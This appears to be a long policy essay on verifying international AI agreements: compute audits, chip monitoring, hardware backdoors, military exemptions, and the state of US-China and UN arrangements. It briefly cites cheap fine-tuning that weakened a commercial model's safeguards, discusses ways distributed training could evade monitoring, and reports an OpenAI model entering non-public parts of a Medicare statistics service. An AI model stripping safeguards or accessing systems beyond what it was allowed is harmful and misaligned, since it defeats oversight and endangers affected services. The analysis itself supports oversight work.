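Some dangerous changes need almost no computing. Gomes cites research in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to weaken a commercial model's safeguards. A compute audit could not detect such a change. At most, it could limit who is able to train the underlying model.

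Distributed training makes it harder to decide which sites are small enough to ignore. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could work together on one large run. Six such clusters would make up the 30,000 chips in the example, and each might be too small for a satellite to identify reliably. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how fast data can pass between groups of chips. A group of 128, for instance, could have fast internal connections and a very slow external one, which could carry text to customers but not the constant updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, but training methods that exchange less data would make the limit less effective.

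The distinction between training and running a model is also becoming less useful. After the main training, developers improve a model by having it attempt many tasks and learn from the results, and much of that work consists of running the model, known as inference. A finished model can also do more if it gets more computing time for each task. A rule that allowed unlimited inference would leave both practices largely unrestricted, but counting all inference would bring ordinary customer service under the rule.

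Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may have to cover inference and the work done after the main training run. Monitoring these activities would mean knowing about every running copy of a model, and they suggest securing the weights well enough to keep them inside a monitored data centre. This would not help with models whose weights are already public.

### Whose chips can both sides trust?

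If inspectors rely on a chip's own reports, they also have to trust the company that designed it and the factory that made it. Chinese inspectors would have reason to doubt an American chip's reports about an American developer. A Chinese operator might worry that foreign monitoring hardware could leak its data or switch off its machines. That worry is reasonable, since four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, but this only helps if the operator believes the hardware has no backdoor.

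Proving that a chip contains nothing hidden is very difficult. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to verify a chip's design and manufacture, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the problem by letting each side supply and trust its own processors, while the optical splitters let each side watch what the other's equipment sends. Sensors outside the chip have a similar advantage because the inspectors own them. Both approaches still need someone to guard the building, and no test of either across a full data centre has been published.

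Amodo cites the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent. American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, using equipment that both governments had agreed on. In an AI version, American and Chinese engineers could build a small monitored cluster together and each try to cheat the other's checks. They could use public models and data, so neither country would have to reveal secrets to test the method.

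## What changes when the same AI serves the armed forces?

Real inspections would be harder than a joint experiment on public models, because the American and Chinese armed forces also want the leading commercial models and the chips that run them. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, for work in combat, intelligence and administration. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a military intelligence tool from Llama, a model that the American company Meta lets anyone download. About a year later Reuters reported that the Chinese state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a combat-support vehicle running on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

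Contracts, research papers and product launches show that frontier AI is already dual-use, though they are weak evidence of what soldiers use in the field. A government that lets inspectors into a data centre to verify one commitment therefore has to consider what else they will learn there.

### Inspections that help an enemy

An inspection strong enough to catch a state cheating may also expose that state to military harm. Political scientists call this the transparency-security trade-off. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) uses it to explain why states keep arming when agreed limits would save both sides money.

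In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret, while the other watches it and could respond with war or an arms build-up of its own. The watching state can sometimes check an agreement with its own satellites and spies. If these are not good enough, the first state has to let inspectors in. For the agreement to work, the inspectors must be likely enough to detect secret arming that it isn't worth trying, but what they learn must not give the watching state such an advantage that it would rather attack or build up its forces than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

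Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where a large enough gain made cheating worthwhile even if detection was certain. The results differ because the dilemma gave a cheater a full year's advantage before the other side reacted, whereas Coe and Vaynman assume that little arming can happen before the other side responds. It is unclear which assumption fits AI better, since nobody knows how quickly a state could turn a newly trained model into a military advantage.

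Their model also assumes that inspectors may miss cheating but never report cheating that didn't happen. They expect a modest rate of false alarms to make deals harder without changing the basic result. The rate may be higher than that for AI, at least if inspectors rely on the power sensors researchers have tested so far.

A simplified version of the theory is that a deal is possible only if:

least inspection that detects cheating ≤ most inspection a state can safely bear

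The dilemma can show how military use affects this. Each state gets 3 a year if both comply and 1 if both cheat, and a cheater gains 2 in the first year. Suppose inspections also cost each state *h* a year, because its rival can exploit what the inspectors learn. Complying is then worth 3 − *h*, so a cheater who is caught loses only 2 − *h* a year. With next year's payoffs worth 0.8 times this year's, that loss has a present value of 4 × (2 − *h*). If the chance of detection is *p*, inspections deter cheating when:

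4 × (2 − *h*) × *p* ≥ 2

With *h* at zero, *p* must be at least 25%, as before. The table applies the formula to two sites, using invented figures. (It leaves out what each state gains from its rival's secrets.)

| Inspection | Chance of detection | Commercial site: cost *h*, and detection needed | Site shared with the armed forces: cost *h*, and detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip counts** | 15% | 0.1, so 26% | 0.4, so 31% |
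| **Chip counts and power sensors** | 40% | 0.4, so 31% | 1.0, so 50% |
| **Access to code and records as well** | 90% | 1.0, so 50% | 1.9, so more than 100% |

At the commercial site, chip counts alone detect too little, but either of the stronger inspections would work. At the shared site, none of the three would work, because the first two detect too little and the third reveals so much that the states would gain almost nothing from the deal. The two sites have the same technology and the same temptation to cheat, and differ only in the value of the other secrets in the building.

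Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three very different cases, including Iraq. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Office. That agency was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing whether an inspection would endanger the regime. But senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide.

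The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. A government that refuses to open a military data centre may be hiding a prohibited training run or protecting other secrets. An inspection body could report the refusal but should not treat it as proof of a violation.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships by treaty without inspections. This worked because a battleship took years to build, in shipyards that spies and journalists could watch. The powers never agreed on limits for armies or air forces, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers and only inspectors could have detected the change. Britain resisted such inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen, giving France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

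During the Cold War, the United States proposed allowing inspectors to visit almost any missile-related site at any time, then concluded that it could not accept such visits itself. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles relied on narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Several privacy-preserving compute checks now under development are similarly meant to answer a specific question without revealing other sensitive details.

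These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the trade-off has probably mattered a great deal. However, Coe and Vaynman chose the cases for variety, not at random. The trade-off can also change. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), which summarises a later book by Vaynman, uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

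An international body could in principle avoid the trade-off by seeing everything and telling the other side only whether the state complied. Coe and Vaynman consider this option, but note that both states would have to trust the body to report cheating and to keep spies out of its teams. Governments have good reason to ask for more than the body's promise, because American intelligence used the work of an earlier commission, UNSCOM, as cover in Iraq.

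### Can anyone tell a military model from a civilian one?

How severe the trade-off is depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* examines two characteristics of 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with.

The first characteristic is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the object looks like, how manufacturers develop it, where states deploy it, and how quickly they can convert one version into the other. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. The second characteristic is integration, or how many uses the technology has in the armed forces and the economy. If it has many, each inspection reveals more about things the agreement doesn't cover.

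Nuclear technology has few uses, but its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors need close access, but they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West German officials discussed inspections in 1967, they worried that the Soviet Union would use them to steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they did not raise any wider military danger.

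Anti-satellite weapons are a harder case, because many ordinary spacecraft can also destroy a satellite and space systems have many other military and civilian uses. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a complete ban, and that inspections might disclose information that could create an unacceptable risk. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and both are widespread. They expect military AI to end up there, and describe the challenges of controlling it as insurmountable.

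That is probably too pessimistic about some parts of AI, because their two questions have different answers for chips, data centres, model weights and deployed systems.

| | Can an observer tell military from civilian use? | What else would an inspection reveal? |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | No, but a count of all chips doesn't depend on it | Little beyond the size of the fleet |
| **Data centres** | Often, if the armed forces have their own sites; rarely in a shared cloud | Other customers' work and, at a military site, a possible target |
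| **Model weights** | No, because the same file can serve both | The weak points of every system that uses the model |
| **Deployed systems** | Sometimes, as with a drone that selects targets | Tactics, plans and sources of intelligence |

A chip that trains a chatbot looks exactly like one that trains a targeting system. This is a serious problem for an auditor if the rule covers only civilian chips, but not if the auditor counts every chip. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles to avoid having to tell civilian and military ones apart. Such a ban would have greatly harmed the civilian economy. MIRI's draft agreement takes roughly this approach to AI by limiting training regardless of who does it, and it would have a similar drawback.

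Data centres vary more in how far they separate military from civilian work. Amazon runs dedicated cloud facilities for classified American government work, which an inspector could identify by their location, guards and separate networks. In an ordinary commercial data centre, a military customer may share a building with banks and hospitals. Dedicated facilities are easier to recognise but more sensitive to inspect, so the separation helps inspectors only if they can exclude those facilities from inspection.

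Model weights fit the dead zone best. A company can submit a file to a civilian evaluator and copy it to a military server the same day, without converting a factory. Meta's terms of use prohibited military applications at the time, but they did not stop the researchers in China. An inspector who obtained the weights of a model in military use might also find inputs that make it fail, which is a serious reason to keep inspectors away.

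Deployed systems vary the most. A drone that chooses its own targets is recognisably military, but a general may use the same software as a law firm to summarise reports. Examining how either system works in practice could expose what the armed forces know and how they plan to fight.

Since capabilities are so hard to limit, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could set rules for behaviour instead. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping took a small step in this direction in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, and described the agreement as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (Rediff, 2026). According to Rediff, the Chinese state news agency's account is vaguer. In it,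 Xi calls for the two countries to keep AI under human control but does not mention military decisions.

A rule like this does not require either country to reveal its models, but it is very hard to check. Foreign observers can see a missile strike, but not whether an officer studied the target for ten minutes or approved it in two seconds. Vaynman and Volpe also concede that other states could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Even so, a rule for behaviour may be the most the two governments will accept for now. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

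### When the test itself is secret

Inspectors who stay out of military sites may still come across military secrets, because the most important model tests are themselves sensitive. For example, evaluators may want to know whether a model could help a state build a nuclear weapon. They would learn little by asking it about basic physics, which textbooks cover. They need to ask about the steps that hold weapons programmes back, and nuclear-armed states classify much of what they know about those steps. Someone who read the test could therefore learn something from the questions alone.

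Governments can test AI models for dangerous nuclear knowledge within their own secrecy rules. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, has done so with Anthropic's models since 2024. An international body would find this much harder. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the recognised nuclear-weapon states have promised not to help other states build nuclear weapons. They would therefore have legal as well as strategic reasons to keep the best test questions from a body with staff from many countries.

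In hacking tests, the model's output is often the sensitive part. If a model breaks into a realistic copy of a company network, the log of the test may contain a working attack on software that thousands of real companies use. The responsible course is usually to tell the software's maker about the flaw, but an intelligence agency might prefer to keep it secret and use it. If officials from several countries read the same log, each would face that choice, and the first to exploit the flaw would gain the most.

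OpenAI's risk labels show how closely such tests resemble an assessment of a weapon. In February 2026 the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" risk for cybersecurity, as a precaution. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model could reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A military cyber unit could use almost the same words to describe what it wants. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities.

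These labels are the company's own judgement, and they do not show that any armed force has used the model for attacks. If an international evaluator published a detailed finding that a model had reached the critical level, it would warn potential victims but also show foreign intelligence services which model to steal. If it withheld the details, rival governments would have to take the finding on trust. The US government restricted foreign access to some American models in 2026, so it probably would not readily share the results that justify such restrictions.

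The Straits Times reports that Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. They could share statistical methods, record-keeping practices, or ways of checking whether a model refuses harmful requests. Sharing tests that need a detailed description of an attack would be much harder.

The body could also reveal less of each result, reporting only whether a model scored above an agreed threshold, much as the missile sensor reported only whether a missile was of the banned type. A government that distrusts the tests could write some of its own, if its rival allowed them to be run. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides might one day conduct the evaluation and disclose only the conclusion. Unlike a human inspector, the system could be erased afterwards. But the two governments would first have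 to agree that they could trust that system, which is very close to the question the evaluation is meant to settle.

### How existing rules exclude the military

Governments have mostly dealt with these problems by leaving military uses out of the rules. Four texts do so in different ways that would matter to anyone drafting a mandate for an AI body.

| Text | What it leaves out | What an outside body still learns |
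|---|---|---|
| **INFCIRC/153, paragraph 14** | Nuclear material while a state uses it in a permitted military activity | The total quantity and composition of the material, and when it returns to peaceful use |
| **EU AI Act, Article 2(3)** | AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Nothing |
| **Council of Europe AI convention, Article 3** | National defence entirely; national security activities if the state chooses | Nothing about defence |
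| **UN scientific panel's mandate** | The military domain | Whatever civilian research reveals |

Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the model agreement for nuclear safeguards, is the most useful precedent because it sets out a procedure. A state that wants to use safeguarded material for a military purpose such as a submarine reactor must first inform the IAEA. It must make clear that this use breaks no promise to keep the material in peaceful use, and that the material will not be used in nuclear weapons while safeguards are suspended. The state and the IAEA then agree on timing and reporting. The IAEA has no right to approve the military activity or to learn classified information about it, but safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

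The EU AI Act exempts military AI without any such procedure. The exemption in Article 2(3) covers only systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a company that sells the same system to hospitals and an army must still follow the Act for the civilian product. The Act's introductory text says that a military system must also comply if someone later uses it for civilian purposes, but nobody has to notify Brussels when a civilian system is put to military use. The Act also leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, even when a private company does the work.

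The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law excludes national defence entirely under Article 3. It also lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, but only on the understanding that these respect international law and democratic institutions. That condition may be hard for others to enforce, because each state decides which of its activities count as protecting national security.

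The UN's scientific panel on AI assesses research and doesn't carry out inspections, so being limited to non-military matters hinders it less than it would hinder an inspection body. The panel can still report that a commercial model has dangerous hacking abilities, because that finding doesn't depend on who uses the model.

An AI treaty could copy the procedure in paragraph 14, but not quite all of its substance. The nuclear rule works because the states concerned have given up one clearly defined thing, nuclear weapons, and can repeat that promise when they withdraw material from inspection. There is no military use of AI that all governments have agreed to give up. A state that withdrew chips from inspection could say how many it took, but it would have no comparable promise to make about how it would use them.

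The boundary is also harder to draw for AI. Trager and colleagues propose an organisation that would cover only civilian AI, which they define as all AI except what is built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. Elsewhere in the same report, they base the distinction on the context in which the technology is used. A treaty would have to choose one definition, because a commercial model that an army later buys would be civilian under the first, while the army's use of it would be military under the second.

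### A training run moves into a military facility

Suppose a treaty requires states to declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP and submit the finished model for testing. In Tarvia, an invented country, a company starts a run of that size, which should take 96 days on 30,000 chips, as in the earlier example. On day 30, the defence ministry takes over the building and declares it a military facility. The staff, the chips and the training run stay the same.

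By then the run has used about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold. The next step depends on the inspectors' mandate.

| Mandate | What the inspectors can establish | What they miss | What Tarvia reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Civilian sites only** | That 30,000 chips left civilian use on day 30 | The rest of the run, and the finished model | Almost nothing |
| **Managed access** | What the chips that they may examine are doing | Anything in the areas that the host closes off, and probably the model's abilities | The site's layout and some of its work |
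| **Chip counts only** | That the 30,000 chips are still there | What the chips are doing | The size of its military computing |

A body with a civilian-only mandate has to leave on day 30. If it has kept a good register, it can tell other governments how many chips were removed and when, which would make most of them suspicious. But it cannot tell them whether the run continued, and it has no right to test the model.

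If the company later put the model on sale, the civilian rules would apply again. The treaty would need to specify that computing done inside the military facility also counts towards the threshold. Otherwise the company could declare only the 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP from the first 30 days and avoid the test. Even with that rule, the model would have existed for some time before the test, possibly with access to military networks.

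Under managed access, the inspectors could enter on agreed terms, as they do in chemical plants. Suppose Tarvia lets them attach power sensors to 20,000 chips but closes a hall containing the other 10,000. If the sensors work, Tarvia can no longer use the monitored chips for the run undetected. The closed hall could still finish the remaining 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, but in about 200 days instead of 66, so the inspectors would have delayed the violation without preventing it. They would also have learned where the ministry keeps its most sensitive machines, which Tarvia might find unacceptable.

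Chip counts would be easier for Tarvia to accept because the inspectors would not examine the software. They would know that 30,000 chips can perform at most about 3.8 × 10^26 useful operations in a year, enough for nearly four runs at the threshold. But if the ministry said that the chips were analysing satellite pictures, the inspectors could not use a count to disprove it. This is why Scher and Thiergart treat locating chips and checking that they are not training a large model as separate tasks. A count would be more informative if the treaty also capped the number of chips at military sites, but the leading states would have to reveal their military computing capacity and then agree to limit it.

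None of the three mandates alone would let the body say that Tarvia had kept its promise, but combining them would help. Tarvia could be required to announce the transfer in advance, accept regular counts while the chips were in military use, and submit any model from the facility for testing before a company sold it. This would follow paragraph 14 fairly closely. However, the armed forces could still train and use an untested model, so the combined mandate would do nothing about an accident inside the military facility or an attack with the model.

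### Is a civilian-only body still worth having?

Trager and colleagues give three reasons to begin with civilian AI. First, private companies were doing most of the leading work. US firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, while the US government invested about $3 billion. Second, governments were already discussing civilian regulation, so an international version looked feasible. Third, arms control tends to be slow and often fails, so waiting for it would delay protection against commercial accidents and misuse. The figures are old, but companies still build the best-known frontier models, including ones the US military buys.

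They also expect civilian rules to influence military AI indirectly. Armed forces that use commercial models would benefit from the tests developers had to pass before selling those models. Inspectors could gain experience at civilian sites, and military officials might find it harder to defend standards lower than those for a customer-service chatbot. The benefit from pre-sale testing seems the most reliable, since it doesn't require the armed forces to change their behaviour. It would be weaker for models that the military had retrained or stripped of safeguards.

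The best objection to a civilian-only body is that it could make things worse, because exempting military AI gives states and companies a reason to move dangerous work out of sight. Trager and colleagues themselves warn that military competition can be more severe than competition between companies, and that states behind the leaders may have the strongest reasons to neglect safety.

A simple example shows when this would happen. Suppose that the world has ten large training runs a year, eight civilian and two military, and that each has a 2% chance of leading to a serious accident. The expected number of accidents is 0.20 a year. A new body halves the risk for the civilian runs that it covers, but two of the eight move into military facilities, where greater secrecy raises their risk to 3%. The expected number becomes:

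6 × 1% + 2 × 3% + 2 × 2% = 0.16

The body is still worth having. If four civilian runs had moved instead of two, the total would be back at 0.20 and the benefit would be gone. (All these figures are invented, and the example counts only accidents, not deliberate attacks.)

A commercial developer that moves a run into a military facility also loses sales if the model stays there, because it can't sell the model to the ordinary customers who provide much of the money for the next one. This should keep many runs in civilian hands unless the state pays enough to replace the lost sales. The exemption is therefore most dangerous where a government funds the work itself or can order a company to cooperate.

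Coe and Vaynman make a similar argument about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Inspectors had close access to reactors and centrifuge plants but did not monitor the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. Critics saw this as a serious gap. Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran might never have accepted inspections that could help an enemy choose targets, and that incomplete monitoring can be enough to support a deal.

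The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a nuclear programme needs large plants that inspectors can watch without entering a military base. Once a state had the chips, it could do all its AI training in an exempt facility. A civilian-only body would therefore need at least a register of chips and a duty on states to report each transfer to military use. Other governments could then see whether the number of chips outside inspection was growing and decide whether the exemption was still acceptable.

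## What have governments accepted so far?

By early December 2026, governments had agreed to compare test methods, appoint a UN panel to assess research on AI, and warn each other about some accidents. Outside the European Union, no government had given an international body the right to examine a frontier model against the wishes of its developer or host state.

### Ten members and no powers

The Network, which ran the joint tests described earlier, is the closest thing to a standing international body for testing models. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China, which leads frontier development along with the United States, is not a member, although Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to the national institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in 2025.

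The Network's members founded it in November 2024 with a joint mission statement that creates no legal duties, and it has no treaty. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) describes the Network's work as exchanging knowledge so that countries can align their practices. The Network can't require a developer to submit a model or a member to publish a result, and each institute contributes only the access to models it has in its own country.

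Until December 2025, the Network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members changed the name at a meeting in San Diego. The British institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the American one had dropped the word. The UK government attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name probably also made membership easier to defend in Washington, where the Trump administration disliked talk of AI safety. Britain became the Network's coordinator, which lets it help shape the work but gives it no authority over other members.

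The Network has since published the guidance for evaluators described earlier, along with a list of agreed practices and open questions. NIST announced the list for the American side in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. France's institute added advice for evaluators with little time or money. According to UK AISI's summary, these evaluators should first establish which decision a test will inform, who will make it, and which results would change it. The Network itself would struggle to follow this advice, because no government has promised to act on its results.

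### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, roughly as follows:

1. The Commission asks a developer for documents and other information.
2. If the answers don't settle whether the developer complies, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's own panel of scientists.
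3. The AI Office can demand access through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code.
4. The Commission can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk, and can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.
5. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fine.

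The EU's AI Act is by far the deepest delegation of authority over frontier AI so far, but it extended an existing legal union to a new product. The 27 member states had already given EU institutions the power to regulate a single market, and they had a court that could enforce the rules. The Commission had also investigated and fined companies under competition law for decades. Governments that wanted to give the Network similar powers would first have to create the law, the court and the means of enforcement.

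Under the Act, most EU governments also give up little sovereignty over their own industry. Apart from France, which has Mistral, few of them have a developer near the frontier, so most of the burden falls on American and Chinese companies. The Act also exempts military systems. It is therefore not evidence that the United States or China might accept a similar inspector.

The Commission could also come into conflict with the US government. If the US government forbade a developer to show the Commission a model, the developer would have to disobey one of them or leave the European market. Nobody has tested this yet. The safety questions that the Commission sent to about ten developers are an early step in the process, and it is not known to have completed an evaluation under the new powers.

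### Britain loses its access and gets it back

Britain has had a similar conflict with Washington, but without a law like the EU's to rely on. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit describes Britain's AI Security Institute as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the leading models. The institute gets early access to American models through voluntary agreements with their developers.

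In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models until US authorities judged them secure. It also reported that Anthropic had not shared the latest version of its Mythos model with the British institute and had not explained why. On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The Reuters account of that story, carried by CNA, describes the original instruction as a request, so it may have had no legal force. The developers still had clear reasons to comply, because the government could restrict their exports.

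Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that the institute would be able to test the latest models before release. When Bloomberg asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He expressed confidence in the arrangement but described no binding commitment from Washington.

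The US administration may reasonably have wanted American officials to test the model first, because new models with strong hacking abilities are dangerous to share before anyone has checked them. But an evaluator that has to wait for another government's approval can miss the whole period in which a test would be useful. A four-week delay would use up nearly all of the 30-day review that Hassabis proposes. The British institute could still test the model after its release, but the results could no longer influence that release.

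Britain and the United States both belong to the Network, and Britain coordinates it, but membership gave the British institute no right of access to any model. The United States had not promised Britain access, so Britain had no broken commitment to cite and could only lobby. By contrast, when Iran shuts out the IAEA's inspectors, other governments can point to the safeguards agreement it has violated.

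Such dependence also gives rivals a reason to doubt an evaluator's findings, even though there is no evidence that the British institute has softened a report to keep its access. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker between the countries that police AI, a difficult role if one of them can cut off Britain's access to models. An international body would have the same problem unless its founding treaty barred host governments from blocking access, or at least set a deadline for them to allow it.

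The US government had already shown that it could stop a finished model. In June 2026 the export-control order mentioned earlier led to an 18-day suspension of two Anthropic models. NDTV Profit says the order blocked their release to foreign nationals, which is narrower than the loss of access for all users that Accascina recounts. Other governments had no vote on the suspension, even though their companies and hospitals may have been using the models.

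### Warnings between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese government called them "in-depth, professional and constructive", but four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to American export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser at the time of the talks, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits as a trap. In November 2024 the two countries nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

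Talks resumed in 2026 after Mythos alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. In May the two presidents agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After their September summit, both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical. The White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote AI, and promised the next exchange "by November" where Beijing promised it "in November".

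Sources differ on how many sessions the US–China AI dialogue has had. China's commerce ministry says the first took place during trade consultations on 20–23 September, led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, citing the US administration, describes the November talks as the first.

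The most relevant statement for a testing body came on 10 November, when Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). China's public summary did not mention testing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), so the exchange was an American expectation rather than an agreed plan.

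In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told leaders of Asia-Pacific economies that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on preventing security risks and to keep AI under human control. The Chinese account of his meeting with Trump describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would start (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

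Trump's two statements can be reconciled. A president can reject a world regulator and still make a deal with one rival, much as Washington and Moscow inspected each other's nuclear bases without an international body. But his rejection of a world regulator makes it less likely that US-China talks will grow into a body with wider membership.

Taiwan's United Daily News (2026) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next session. Neither government is known to have published an account of that session, so it is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. The presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen, but a summit conversation is a poor substitute for specialists comparing tests.

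### What counts as an incident?

Neither the United States nor China has publicly defined an incident. When the two sides announced the channel, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which events would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that both points were still unclear, and added that nobody had said who would staff the channel. The Shenzhen meeting produced no public definition either.

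Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* give different examples of what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

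In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. If an OpenAI model did the same to a Chinese service, the United States would have to report it under Triolo's trigger, but probably not under Chan's. If it went unreported, China might discover the break-in itself and wonder whether it was an accident or an attack. A low reporting threshold reduces that danger, but it also requires each government to tell a rival more often what its country's models can do.

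Triolo adds that both governments first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to them. According to CNA, Trump's AI task force announced such a requirement for American developers on 9 October, covering security incidents involving their models. Triolo also wants dedicated technical staff and thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

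Two sets of researchers argue for keeping AI talks between the US and China modest. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the two countries to exchange technical practices without negotiating over export controls or access to American models. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend learning from the two countries' talks on military safety at sea, which date from 1998. They conclude that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending.

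The maritime example is only partly encouraging, because China cancelled those talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in 2024. Export controls will also be hard to keep out of the dialogue. The US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing threatened countermeasures, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports. A dialogue led by the officials who handle trade disputes may be especially easy to suspend during a trade dispute.

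### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's arrangements have far more members. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution that created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and publish an annual assessment of research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The resolution asks that their work be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

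The panel has some independence, since governments don't negotiate its findings line by line. But its mandate excludes the military domain, and it has no right to obtain unpublished test results or examine a model, so it will know less about dangerous capabilities if developers publish less about them.

Agreement on the panel did not last. When the Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States objected that the UN was overreaching. China's foreign ministry repeated in September that China supports a central role for the UN, although China gives up little by doing so while the UN has no inspectors.

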